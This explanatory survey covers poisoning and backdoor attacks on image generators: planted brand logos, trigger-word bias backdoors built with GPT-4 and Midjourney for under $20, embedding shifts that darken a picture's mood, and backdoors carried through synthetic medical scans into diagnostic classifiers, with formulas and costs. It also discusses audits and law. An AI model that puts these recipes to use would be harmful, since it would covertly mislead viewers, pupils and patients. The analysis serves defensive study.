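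### Is a quarter of the training data realistic?

Whether hidden brand placement can work depends on how the poisoned pictures reach the user. An outsider could not plant enough of them on the web. Poisoning a quarter of LAION-400M would take over 100 million pictures, about 2,500 times as many as $60 worth of expired domains would have covered.

In the *Silent Branding Attack* scenario, by contrast, the attacker publishes the whole dataset and can poison as much of it as they like. If users train on nothing else, a poisoned share of 25% or even 100% is realistic, but they may add pictures of their own. If an agency mixes 500 poisoned pictures with 1,500 of its own, the share falls to 25%, and with 9,500 of its own it falls to 5%. The trigger-free results stop at 25%, so how quickly the effect fades below that level is an open question.

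An attacker can poison far fewer training pictures if the logo only has to appear when a prompt contains a trigger. The researchers tested two triggers, the word "backpack" and the phrase "4K, high quality", which many people add to their prompts out of habit. With 1% of the training pictures poisoned, the logo appeared in 6.5% of generated pictures for the phrase and 8.5% for the word. With 5% poisoned, it appeared in 45.5% and 48.5%, more than the trigger-free attack achieved with every training picture poisoned. As with Nightshade, the effect depends on the share of poisoned pictures for a given concept, and practically every training picture paired with the trigger contains the logo.

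Chang and colleagues also tested an even lower share of poisoned data, 0.5%, using genuine photographs. They downloaded 125 pictures with clear Pepsi branding, had a captioning model describe them and changed "pepsi cola" to "cola" in the captions. They then copied these pairs to make 500, added them to 100,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1. After four passes through the data, 3.4% of the pictures for cola prompts showed a logo that people could recognise as Pepsi's. The figure was 29.0% after six passes and 54.8% after ten. In the earlier count, the same model had produced no clear cola logos. The researchers' own filter could not separate the Pepsi pictures from the rest.

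The most plausible brand attack is therefore the one triggered by a common product word, rather than the trigger-free one. It requires only ordinary product photographs with slightly vague captions. Nobody has shown how well it works when the training data already contains thousands of images of other colas. The model had also probably been trained on Pepsi images before the attack, so a new logo might need more pictures.

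An attacker may not need to tamper with the training data. Some image services save time by storing half-finished pictures from earlier prompts and starting similar new requests from them. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how an ordinary customer could submit prompts that mention a logo, 50 per logo in the tests, so that other customers' pictures start from the stored branded drafts. The logo did not always appear in the final picture, especially when the service reused only the first few steps. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (2026) applies the idea to image editing, which advertisers use more often than generating images from scratch.

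### Logos that spread to a second model

Generated pictures often end up online, where other people collect them as training data. The trigger-free attack study fine-tuned a second model on pictures made by the first and repeated this four times.

| Trial | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 43% |
| 2 | 48% | 41% |
| 3 | 43% | 35% |
| 4 | 18% | 7% |

The second model's rate was more than 80% of the first model's in three trials but only about 40% in the fourth, where the first model's rate was lowest. A logo that starts at a rate of 10.5% might therefore disappear quickly.

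In the first trial, the second model reached 43%, although directly poisoning half the Midjourney set gave only 25.6%. The pictures used for the second round may have contained the logo more often than the first model's average output. In practice, someone collecting pictures from the web would also mix the first model's pictures with many from other sources. The experiment shows that a logo can pass from one model to the next without further work by the attacker, but it is weak evidence that a logo would spread through the wider supply of training data.

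### Who would be harmed

The first victim is the advertiser who used the model in good faith. A coffee start-up could pay for a campaign in which some cups carry another company's logo. It would have to withdraw the pictures, and the other company could complain about the use of its trademark. The damage could be much greater if the logo belongs to a company with a bad reputation, or if the model inserts a hate symbol instead, which *Silent Branding Attack* names as a possible misuse.

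The harm to rival brands is less visible. If a popular model generates one chain's burger whenever a prompt says "burger", other chains are left out of images where they might have appeared, including those in thousands of menus, blog posts and school worksheets unrelated to advertising. Rivals may never find out, because there is no ad purchase or billboard to reveal the placement.

Viewers see advertising that they have no way of recognising as such. How much this harms them depends on whether it influences them.

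The company whose logo appears may not be responsible. A competitor could plant the logo to cause a scandal, or an enthusiastic fan could do it, and the picture would look the same in each case.

### What brief exposure to a brand does

*Silent Branding Attack* bases its commercial argument on the mere-exposure effect, the finding that people tend to like things more if they have seen them before. It relies on an experiment by Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980), who flashed irregular octagons on a screen for a thousandth of a second each. Participants later did no better than chance at telling the old shapes from new ones, but when asked which they liked more, they chose the old shape about 60% of the time.

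A study by the marketing researchers Ferraro, Bettman and Chartrand (2009) is closer to the case of a planted logo than the research with octagons, because it used a brand and measured which product people chose. The researchers showed people photographs of everyday scenes, some of which happened to include a particular brand of bottled water, and then offered them a free bottle. People who had not noticed the brand chose it more often when more of the photographs had included it.

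This makes an effect plausible, particularly for a new brand that people have no opinion about yet. But participants in such studies see the pictures in one sitting and choose soon afterwards. Someone who scrolls past one branded cup on Monday and another on Thursday gets much weaker exposure. People who notice a placement may also resent it. Neither marketing study of image models measured any of this. Vice and colleagues write about manipulating users' sentiments, but they measured the content of pictures, not the opinions of people who saw them.

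Even if hidden brand placement has an effect too small to detect in one person, it may be worth money across a billion pictures, as is usual in advertising. An effect that small would also make harm to an individual viewer very hard to prove.

### The rules on undisclosed advertising

American, European and British law all restrict advertising that hides its commercial purpose. None of the rules below was written for logos in generated images, so predicting how a court would apply them is partly guesswork.

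In the United States, the main rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The Commission's 2015 policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements treats an advertisement as deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about its commercial nature in a way that matters to their decisions. Y-Tech takes money to put X-Co burgers into pictures that users believe to be neutral, which fits this description fairly well. Its best defence would be to compare the practice to product placement in films and television. In 2005 the Commission declined to require on-screen disclosure of such placements, largely because a product that merely appears makes no claim about its quality. A logo on a cup in a generated picture makes no such claim either. But film audiences know that placement exists, while someone who types "burger" has no reason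 to expect a sponsored picture.

In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a hidden commercial purpose as a misleading omission if it is likely to change what an average consumer decides to buy. The directive also bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content in the media, whatever its effect on consumers. It is doubtful whether an image generated on request counts as editorial content, so a case would more likely depend on the general rule and on evidence that the placement was likely to influence consumers. Because the directive protects only consumers, businesses that use the same model, such as advertising agencies, have to rely on their contracts and on narrower rules against misleading advertising.

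Two newer European laws offer only limited help. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each advertisement and name the company behind it, but in a campaign with a planted logo, the label would name only the agency's client, not the brand whose logo was planted. The AI Act prohibits subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and an unwanted preference for a soft drink is unlikely to count as such harm.

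The United Kingdom has similar consumer rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, with stronger enforcement. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide for itself that a company has broken them and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The advertising industry's own code also requires marketing to be obviously identifiable as marketing. An ordinary campaign with a planted logo would appear to meet this requirement, because viewers know that they are looking at an advertisement, even if they don't know that it also promotes a second brand.

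All these rules work best against a provider that secretly sells placements, because there is a payment, a contract and a company to fine. They work badly when someone else poisons a dataset. In that case the provider has hidden nothing, the agency did not know it was publishing the logo, and the only guilty party may be an anonymous user of a file-sharing site.

### Openly labelled advertising in AI products

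Advertising in AI products is not deceptive in itself. Vice and colleagues noted in 2023 that Google had shown advertisements in its search engine's generated answers. They considered this normal business but argued that providers have a duty to be open about it. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. It marks them as sponsored, places them below ChatGPT's answers and has promised that they do not influence those answers.

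A user who sees such a label can ignore the advertisement or allow for the sponsor's interest. The user can do neither when the advertisement is a logo painted onto a cup in the requested image. The logo also stays there when the user downloads the image and shares it.

The technique for doing this commercially already exists. *BrandFusion* (2026) proposes a system in which several AI agents cooperate to place advertisers' brands in videos generated from users' prompts. The system aims to keep the video true to the user's request while making the brand recognisable and natural-looking. These aims conflict because a prominent brand looks forced and a subtle one may go unnoticed. BAGM's hypothetical provider faces the same trade-off.

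A provider could offer brand placement honestly by giving users free videos in return, naming the sponsor before they start, and attaching a notice to the file. Users could then decide whether to accept, and an agency working for a rival brand would know to pay for the version without sponsors.

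## Planted bias in educational images

A teacher can spot a coffee chain's logo in a lesson picture, but can't detect a planted bias from one picture. If the teacher asks for a doctor reading a chart and gets an elderly man, the picture fits the prompt, as would a doctor of any other age or sex, because the prompt mentioned neither. The bias is visible only in the proportions across many pictures, which a teacher who needs one picture never sees.

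### Two ordinary words as a trigger

Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, planted biases in Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Each trigger is a pair of ordinary words, a noun with a verb or an adjective. One altered model draws a bald president with a red tie when a prompt contains both "president" and "writing", but either word alone is meant to have no effect.

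The researchers produced their training examples almost entirely with commercial AI tools:

1. GPT-4 writes short prompts that contain both trigger words and the chosen trait, such as "Black doctor reading ancient medical texts", and expands them into the detailed style that suits the image generator Midjourney.
2. Midjourney draws the pictures.
3. The attacker deletes the trait from each caption. The caption is still true, but it no longer mentions the doctor's skin colour.
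4. The attacker keeps the pairs whose CLIP score reaches 0.3, the cut-off used for LAION-400M. About 78% do.
5. The attacker mixes 400 of these pairs with 800 ordinary ones, half containing only the first trigger word and half only the second, and fine-tunes the model on all of them.

The model learns from the ordinary image-caption pairs to include the trait only when a prompt contains both words. A filter for mismatched captions would not flag the planted pairs, because their captions match the images.

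For each bias, the researchers wrote 300 varied prompts containing both trigger words and generated 20 pictures per prompt. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, then checked the pictures for the trait. On a sample of 500 pictures, its answers matched human judgements 98% of the time for skin colour and 90% for a top hat.

| Trigger words | Planted trait | Model | Clean model | Altered model | Increase |
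|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| professor, cinematic | Woman | SDXL | 8.6% | 68.5% | 8.0 times |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | Stable Diffusion 2 | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.9 times |
| president, writing | Bald, red tie | SDXL | 12.0% | 64.6% | 5.4 times |
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | Stable Diffusion 2 | 18.2% | 80.8% | 4.4 times |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2 | 13.5% | 50.2% | 3.7 times |
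| Chinese, eating | Old person | SDXL | 43.9% | 68.8% | 1.6 times |

Naseh and colleagues summarise this as a four- to eightfold rise, which fits five of the six cases if 3.7 is rounded up to four. In the sixth, the clean model already drew an old person 44% of the time, which left less room for an increase. They also ran one simple prompt 1,000 times for each bias, and the trait appeared in about 94% of pictures on average, but varied prompts are closer to real use.

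The researchers tested quality by measuring how well the pictures matched their prompts. With both trigger words present, CLIP scores (multiplied by 100 here) were around 20 and differed from the clean model's by at most 0.1. This gives an attacker only limited reassurance, because the score indicates that the picture still shows a doctor with a book but doesn't measure whether it looks good. The researchers list low image quality among the limitations of their work. They also argue that users overlook other details as long as the picture matches the prompt, but they didn't test this on users.

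The biases also appeared when prompts didn't contain the full word pairs. In the model biased toward female professors, "professor" alone produced a woman in 59.7% of pictures, up from 14.7%. Adding more ordinary examples to the training data reduced this effect.

The attack costs an estimated $12.80 to $17.80, including $10 to $15 for about 500 Midjourney requests and the rest for GPT-4. The peer-reviewed version, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025), gives $10 to $15. Neither estimate includes computing time for fine-tuning, which an attacker can avoid by uploading the pictures and waiting for a developer to collect them. The largest training set that the researchers tried had 400 poisoned pairs among 200,000 (0.2%), and the resulting model was still much more biased than the clean one. Further training on up to 50,000 clean pictures weakened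 the bias but didn't remove it.

At web scale, a rare pair of words could even help the attacker. Only 1,005 captions in LAION-400M contain both "president" and "writing", so 400 poisoned image-caption pairs would increase that number by about 40%. No one has tested whether this is enough in a full training run, where the model also learns about presidents from all the other captions that mention them.

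Rare pairs of trigger words make a backdoor hard to find, but they also limit how many pupils it influences, because few people activate it. The researchers searched two collections of prompts that people had typed into image generators, found too few with both trigger words, and had GPT-4 write all the test prompts.

### Changing the mood of a picture

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, shifted the emotional tone of generated images by adding a vector to the text encoder's output before it reached the denoiser. The attack required no trigger and no fine-tuning of the image model.

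To find out what to add, they had GPT-4 write 200 neutral descriptions of people and then insert gloomy adjectives. "A group of friends has a picnic in the park" became a noisy group of unruly friends with a chaotic picnic in an untidy park. The average difference between the encoder's outputs for the two versions gives a direction:

v_diff = (1/N) · Σ (v_i,negative − v_i,neutral)

When a user types a prompt, the added module computes

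v_new = v_user + a(v_user) ⊙ v_diff

- v_user is the encoder's output for the user's prompt, a table of 77 rows with 1,024 numbers each in Stable Diffusion 2.1.
- a is a small network that decides how strongly to apply each part of the direction to this particular prompt.
- ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry.

The prompt stays the same. In one picture, a smiling woman closes her mouth and looks more serious. In another, of a group eating cake, one person now frowns and another now has grey hair. Adding the full direction to every prompt, without the small network, also worked but changed the pictures more.

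LLaVA compared the altered pictures with those the clean model generated from the same noise. It rated 80.2% of the altered pictures more negative after the negative shift and 83.7% more positive after a positive one. The module was trained only on descriptions of people, yet it also made 89% of landscapes and street scenes more negative. It also worked on newer designs, raising the share of "more negative" ratings from 8% to about 65% for FLUX and from 11% to 91% for MUSE, which isn't a diffusion model.

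LLaVA's verdicts need some caution. As a control, Huang and colleagues showed it two copies of the same picture. It reported a difference in mood in 21% of cases for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and rated one copy more positive in 47% of cases for SDXL. The researchers take the second result as a sign that SDXL draws cheerful pictures, but because the two pictures were identical, an error by LLaVA is a better explanation.

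The test with people is more convincing, although only 24 took part. Each saw 20 pairs of pictures, one original and one altered. They chose the altered picture as the more negative one 67.3% of the time and the original 8.9%. When asked which had probably been tampered with, they chose the altered one 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7%. They noticed the difference in mood but could not tell which picture had been tampered with, and a teacher would not have the original for comparison.

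Huang and colleagues also point out that a provider could switch the module on only for certain internet addresses. A school district might then receive gloomier pictures than everyone else, and an auditor who tested the service from another city would find nothing.

Roh, Yuan and Mao (2024), in *FAMEBIAS*, manipulated the encoder's output more crudely. They replaced the output for an occupation with a mixture:

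e_new = 1.5 · e_person + 0.3 · e_occupation

The vision-language model LLaVA examined 960 pictures, each mixing one of ten occupations with one of eight public figures. It recognised the public figure in 53% of them and the occupation in 65%. Pictures mixing "doctor" with Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, always showed Modi and never a recognisable doctor. A pupil who asks for a picture of a chef and gets one of Barack Obama will notice, so this is a poor way to slant lessons secretly.

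### Textbooks, slides and pupils' own pictures

None of these experiments took place in a school, so their consequences for teaching are inferred. How easily someone could spot a slant depends mostly on how many pictures they see together.

Textbook publishers have the best chance of noticing planted bias, because an editor who reviews 200 illustrations for one book can count how many of the professors are women. A publisher that already keeps such counts might catch a planted gender bias by accident, but it probably doesn't count traits such as baldness or worried expressions.

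A teacher making slides usually looks at a few pictures and picks one. The teacher will check for factual errors, such as a heart with the wrong number of chambers or a modern object in a Roman scene, but a single picture can't show how often the model produces a particular feature. A shift in mood is even harder to detect. If a geography lesson shows a gloomy street in one country beside a sunny street in another, it makes a comparison the teacher never intended. Huang and colleagues applied their shift to every prompt and didn't test one limited to a particular country, but a hosted service could add that condition with a few lines of code.

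Pupils who generate their own pictures have less knowledge to judge them by, but a class of thirty can compare results. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of a clean model's pictures and 50% of an altered one's. If the whole class enters the same prompt and displays the pictures together, about 15 will show the trait instead of three. Pupils working alone on different topics would not see this pattern.

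### How pictures affect what people believe

Research on pictures and beliefs gives some reason for concern, but none of the studies below tested a deliberately manipulated model. They used ordinary photographs, films, search results or pictures from unaltered generators.

The largest study compared online images with text, analysing over a million images and billions of words for about 3,500 social categories such as "nurse" and "banker". The researchers then asked 450 people to look up occupations in either Google Images or Google News, according to Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias*. People who had searched for images were more likely to report gender-biased associations afterwards. Gilbert (2024) reports that the bias towards men was over four times as strong in the images as in the text, and Neuroscience News adds that the effect on people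 also lasted longer for images.

The evidence on generated pictures is mixed. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which seeing varied AI-generated faces reduced participants' racial and gender biases, while seeing less varied ones increased them. But people who briefly saw stereotyped pictures of occupations from SDXL did not become more biased on a test of implicit gender bias, perhaps because their bias was already strong.

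Few experiments have used real lesson materials. Good, Woodzicka and Wingfield (2010) gave high-school pupils the same chemistry text with different photographs. Girls understood the text better when the photographs showed female scientists, and boys understood it better when they showed male scientists. The study was small, and later replications have given mixed support to the theory behind it, that reminders of a stereotype impair performance. Butler, Zaromb and colleagues (2009) had students read accurate history texts and watch clips from popular films about the same events. When a film contradicted the text, students often remembered the film's version unless they had received a specific warning about the error, and a teacher cannot give such a warning about a slant that nobody has noticed.

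All this makes it plausible that a planted bias would influence pupils, especially on subjects they know little about. It doesn't show how large the influence would be when the biased images are a small part of what a child sees in a week.

### How to measure a slant

Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, define the bias of a model towards an attribute a when the prompt mentions a concept c as

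Bias(c, a) = P(a | c) − P_desired(a | c)

Bias here means the difference between the share of pictures with an attribute, which anyone can count, and the share there ought to be, which people disagree about. The altered model drew a woman for 59.7% of "professor" prompts, and the clean model did so for 14.7%. If the desired share is half, the altered model is off by about 10 percentage points and the clean one by about 35, so by this standard the attack made the model fairer. To detect tampering, an investigator therefore has to compare the model with its clean version, not with an ideal.

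Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tried to measure bias without choosing an ideal to compare against. They used a captioning model to describe each picture and computed three numbers from the descriptions. They tested these measures on clean models and on versions they had deliberately biased towards brands.

Distribution bias starts with a count of how often each object appears. The researchers sort the counts, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and compute the area under the resulting curve:

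B_D = Σ (n_i + n_(i+1)) / 2

The area is larger when objects are evenly spread than when a few dominate. Even the clean Stable Diffusion model produced 1,326 mentions of "man" and 940 of "woman" for prompts that specified neither.

Jaccard hallucination compares the objects X in the prompt with the objects Y in the caption, averaged over all pictures:

H_J = average of (1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|)

If the prompt mentions a president and a letter and the picture also contains a red tie, the two sets differ in one object out of three, so the value is 0.33. If the picture instead makes the president bald, the captioner may list no new object, and the value stays at zero.

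The generative miss rate is the share of pictures that a classifier does not recognise as what the prompt asked for. It works for detecting crude manipulation, but it should barely change with the biases that Naseh and colleagues planted, because their pictures all match the prompts. None of the three measures can replace a direct count of the trait in question.

### An audit with 20 pictures

If an auditor knows which prompt and which trait to check, the count is quick. Take the 10% and 50% from the classroom example. The auditor generates 20 pictures and raises the alarm if at least six show the trait. A clean model will show it in two pictures on average and an altered one in ten. The binomial distribution gives the error rates:

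P(false alarm) = Σ C(20, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(20−k) for k = 6 to 20 ≈ 1.1%

P(miss) = Σ C(20, k) · 0.5^20 for k = 0 to 5 ≈ 2.1%

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 20. A threshold of five would lower misses to 0.6% but raise false alarms to 4.3%.

Smaller biases take more images to detect. For the old Chinese person, where the rate rose from 43.9% to 68.8%, the formula used earlier for logos gives about 58 images from each model.

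The audit is harder when the auditor doesn't know the trigger and has to test every word pair. Pairing 1,000 nouns with 1,000 verbs and adjectives gives one million combinations, so the same audit needs 20 million pictures. A single graphics card making one picture a second would take about 231 days. The audit would also raise around 11,000 false alarms, though retesting those pairs would add only about 225,000 pictures. OpenAI says people make more than 3 billion pictures a week with its models, so a large provider could afford such an audit, but a school could not, even though the attack itself costs less than $20.

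Even 20 million pictures are enough to detect a planted bias only if the auditor knows which trait to look for. Checking the same pictures for 100 possible traits, each with a natural rate of 10%, would produce over a million false alarms.

A planted bias can leak to single words, so testing words one at a time can find it with far fewer pictures. In the model with the dark-skinned doctor, "doctor" alone raised the rate from 16.6% to 33.9%, a difference that can be detected with about 95 pictures from each model. At that number, testing 2,000 single words takes 190,000 pictures per model instead of 20 million. But this method would have missed the yellow wall, because "president" alone only raised the rate from 19.4% to 20.4%.

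A school can also limit the audit to the prompts it uses. If a history course relies on 50 prompts, 1,000 pictures are enough to cover them all, with at most a 50% chance of a false alarm for any one trait. This doesn't test the other pairs, but pupils won't see pictures made from those in the course.

### Planted or inherited

A school can learn from an alarm that the trait is more common than expected, but not that somebody planted it. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) analysed 1,344 pictures from DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. They found that women were under-represented, and that how much varied with the prompt and the platform. A difference between two services is therefore normal and not a sign of tampering.

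A better clue that a bias was planted is a trait that depends on an odd combination of words. A stereotype about presidents absorbed from the web should appear whether the president is writing, walking or giving a speech. In the altered SDXL model, the bald president with the red tie appeared in 18.6% of pictures for "president", 1.0% for "writing" and 64.6% for both words together. Training data with hundreds of pictures sharing the same unmentioned trait, or a clean earlier version of the model that lacks the slant, would be stronger evidence, but schools that use a hosted service have neither. A careful attacker could also exaggerate a stereotype that the model already has, and the result would look like ordinary bias.

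A biased picture affects a pupil in the same way whether or not someone planted the bias. A school that finds bias in its pictures should replace them or add others, and it doesn't need to prove intent first.

The school's next step depends on whether the bias was inherited or planted. Published studies often document inherited bias, and it mostly follows patterns that a teacher can anticipate and discuss in class. Whoever planted a bias chose its topic and may have planted others that the audit didn't cover, so the school has reason to stop using the model altogether. Methods for removing ordinary bias may also fail against planted bias. When Huang and colleagues applied two of them to their negative shift, its success rate fell only from 80.2% to 78.2% with one and 79.6% with the other.

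Some planted biases might be welcome. Many schools would like to see more female professors in generated images, and a provider can make that change openly, as OpenAI did when it announced that DALL-E 2 would generate more diverse people. A teacher who knows about the change can decide whether it suits a lesson on present-day careers or one on a university in 1850.

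## Manipulated generators in healthcare

A planted change in synthetic scans could enter diagnostic software unnoticed and cause wrong diagnoses, whereas a clinician can reject a bad picture in a patient leaflet.

### Pictures that people look at

Unmanipulated image models make many mistakes in medical pictures, so errors caused by manipulation can be harder to recognise as deliberate. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* describes a test in which Temsah and colleagues generated 110 pictures of normal hearts and congenital heart diseases with DALL-E 3. Of these, 80.8% were anatomically incorrect or fabricated, and 85.2% contained incorrect text. In another study in the review, none of three generators consistently drew a skull, heart or brain that was both detailed and accurate.

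Newer models draw medical pictures more accurately. *Dall-E in hand surgery* compared three OpenAI models on pictures for patients. When asked for a dislocated thumb, GPT-4o drew a swollen, bruised thumb at an unnatural angle, while DALL-E 3 got the anatomy wrong and showed no clear dislocation. As accuracy improves, a planted error should be easier to find in a test, but clinicians may check each picture less carefully. Leaving the check to another AI model is risky. According to the review, ChatGPT-4o rated AI illustrations of corneal procedures more favourably than human reviewers did.

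Skin tone is a more persistent problem. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* examined 9,060 pictures of patients with 29 diseases from Adobe Firefly, Bing Image Generator, Meta Imagine and Midjourney. Twelve raters recorded the patients' apparent sex, age, weight and ethnicity. The pictures did not match real disease statistics and showed too many White people and people of normal weight. More recently, *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care* (2026) found white skin in every skin cancer picture it obtained from ChatGPT and Gemini. People of colour get skin cancer less often but tend to have a worse prognosis, partly because doctors diagnose it later. Their cancers also often appear in less common places, such as the soles of the feet and the nail beds.

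*Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence* points out that photographs of skin conditions on dark skin have long been scarce. Generated pictures could in principle help fill that gap, but those in the 2026 study already showed only white skin. If an attacker had altered the model to produce that result, an auditor who compared it with the clean model would find no difference.

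A clinician would probably find a planted product harder to notice than a planted anatomical error, just as a teacher might overlook a toothpaste brand in a picture of a dentist. This is an inference, because none of the brand experiments used medical pictures.

### From a generator to a patient

Generated scans can also affect patients indirectly, through a diagnostic classifier trained on them. A developer writes prompts that describe patients and their diseases, and a generator draws a scan for each prompt. The developer labels each scan according to its prompt, so a scan generated from "pneumonia" counts as a case of pneumonia. The classifier then learns from the labelled scans, usually together with real ones, and a hospital uses it on patients.

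*RoentGen* (2022) built an early generator for chest X-rays by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on real X-rays and radiologists' summaries of them. It tested the generated pictures with a classifier trained on real X-rays and measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with a disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Averaged over five conditions, the classifier scored 0.50 on pictures from the original Stable Diffusion and 0.81 on pictures from the fine-tuned model. Adding RoentGen's pictures to real ones in training improved a classifier by 5%, and training on synthetic pictures alone improved it by 3%.

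Its successor, RoentGen-v2, also accepts the patient's age, sex and ethnicity. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, used it to make 565,154 X-rays. A radiologist who spent one minute on each would need about five working years to look through them. The researchers compared a classifier trained only on about 66,000 real X-rays with two that also used the synthetic ones. Four of their five test sets gave these AUROC values:

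| Test set | Real X-rays only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (same source as the training data) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | about 0.78 |

Training on synthetic X-rays before real ones also reduced the gap in missed diagnoses between patient groups by 19.3%. Developers therefore have good reasons to use such data, especially for groups with few real scans. The real training set contained 2,452 X-rays of Asian patients, while the synthetic set contained 97,903. A manipulated generator could do the most damage in these groups, because they have the fewest real scans to dilute a planted change.

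*Advancing Multimodal Medical Image Generation* (Chen and Ng, 2025) describes MINIM, which generates several types of medical images from text, as a way to make up for scarce data on rare diseases and under-represented patients.

Both versions of RoentGen started from Stable Diffusion, so they could have inherited a manipulation from it. Further training might remove it. In the BadT2I experiments described earlier, a planted patch survived 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, and Moroianu and colleagues trained RoentGen-v2 for the same number of steps. But X-rays resemble a general model's original training pictures much less than ordinary fine-tuning images do, so the comparison is only suggestive.

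### Whether a backdoor passes to the classifier

The clearest evidence that a manipulated generator can compromise a classifier trained on its images comes from pictures of everyday objects. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, overlaid a faint pattern on every training picture of one class, such as golf balls, and trained a diffusion model on the result. The model learned the pattern as part of what golf balls look like and reproduced it whenever someone asked for one. A classifier trained on the model's output then learned to associate the pattern with golf balls. An attacker could then add the pattern to any picture, and the classifier would tend to label it "golf ball". Checking the training labels would not have exposed the manipulation, because they were all correct.

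The researchers trained the classifier on equal numbers of real and synthetic pictures. Only the synthetic pictures of one class in ten carried the pattern, so it appeared in 5% of the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time with the easiest pattern to transfer, slightly more often than when the researchers poisoned the classifier's data directly (96.8%). With four other patterns, it succeeded 63–80% of the time. When only half of the generator's pictures of the target class carried a pattern, the rates fell to 14–76%.

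With each pattern, the classifier was at least 94.1% accurate on ordinary pictures, compared with 93.8% for a classifier trained without synthetic data, so a developer would have seen a small improvement and no sign of a problem.

Training a large generator from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ordinary fine-tuning with a fine-grained pattern gave a success rate of only 2.5%, because the model's compression blurs small details and the denoiser treats them as noise. They solved this with a pattern that survives blurring and a new objective:

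L = L_other + λ·L_target + λ_e·max(0, m_e − Δ_early) + λ_l·max(0, m_l − Δ_late)

- L_other is the usual denoising error on clean pictures of the other classes.
- L_target is the same error on pictures of the target class with the pattern.
- Δ_early and Δ_late measure how differently the model treats the clean and patterned versions of a picture in the early and late denoising steps.
- m_e and m_l are the smallest differences that the attacker accepts. The model pays a penalty if it falls below them.
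- λ, λ_e and λ_l are weights.

This raised the success rate to 46.5%, and the easiest pattern reached 63.7%. Without special treatment of the other classes, the fine-grained pattern leaked into them and the rate fell to 0.2%. The two higher rates are somewhat inflated because the patterns in the test were stronger than the planted ones. Even so, the resulting classifiers defeated two standard defences, one that removes neurons rarely active on clean pictures and one that tries to reconstruct possible triggers.

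Not every backdoor spreads this way. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied language models with a backdoor that made them refuse requests. A second model trained on their text picked up the backdoor weakly or not at all, probably because text produced without the trigger contains little trace of it. Training on the first model's full output probabilities could transfer much more of the backdoor. The attack in *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) hides a trigger in the outline or map that guides a picture, so synthetic data should be clean if a developer's inputs never contain that trigger. By contrast, Lu and colleagues planted something that appears in ordinary output, as did the researchers whose logo spread to a second model.

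### The medical evidence

Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, tested poisoning on medical images. They simulated four hospitals that trained a shared generator without exchanging patient data. The generator was a generative adversarial network, an older design in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. One hospital added a small patch to all its skin lesion images or chest X-rays.

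The generator produced pictures too distorted to use for diagnosis, rather than learning to insert the patch discreetly. For benign skin lesions, the pictures' measured distance from real images rose by up to 54%. A classifier trained with these pictures added could perform worse than one trained on real images alone. Anyone who looked at the pictures would notice the sabotage. The researchers could also counter it by giving less weight to a hospital whose training errors repeatedly stood out. With this defence, adding synthetic pictures raised the accuracy of a skin lesion classifier trained on 500 real images per class from 73% to 80%.

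Backdoor attacks through training data also work with medical images. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a chest X-ray classifier by changing a few pixels in some of its training images. The classifier still reached an AUROC of up to 0.85 on clean images.

No published experiment appears to have traced a hidden change from a text-to-image generator of medical scans through to a diagnosis. There is some evidence for each step, but the strongest evidence for transfer comes from images of golf balls and aeroplanes. Medical generators built on Stable Diffusion use the same kind of compression and denoising as the generators in those experiments, so a coarse pattern could probably pass through them too.

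### A worked example: missed pneumonia in young patients

A trigger pattern is hard to use against patients because someone has to insert it into their X-rays. An attacker who instead plants a correlation between a patient group and a wrong label doesn't need access to the hospital.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) planted such correlations in real data. They changed a share of the pneumonia labels on one patient group's X-rays to "no finding" and trained a classifier on the result. Patients under 20, who made up 6% of the training set, were the most vulnerable age group. When they changed three quarters of the pneumonia labels for patients under 20, the classifier missed significantly more pneumonia cases in this group, but its overall performance did not change significantly.

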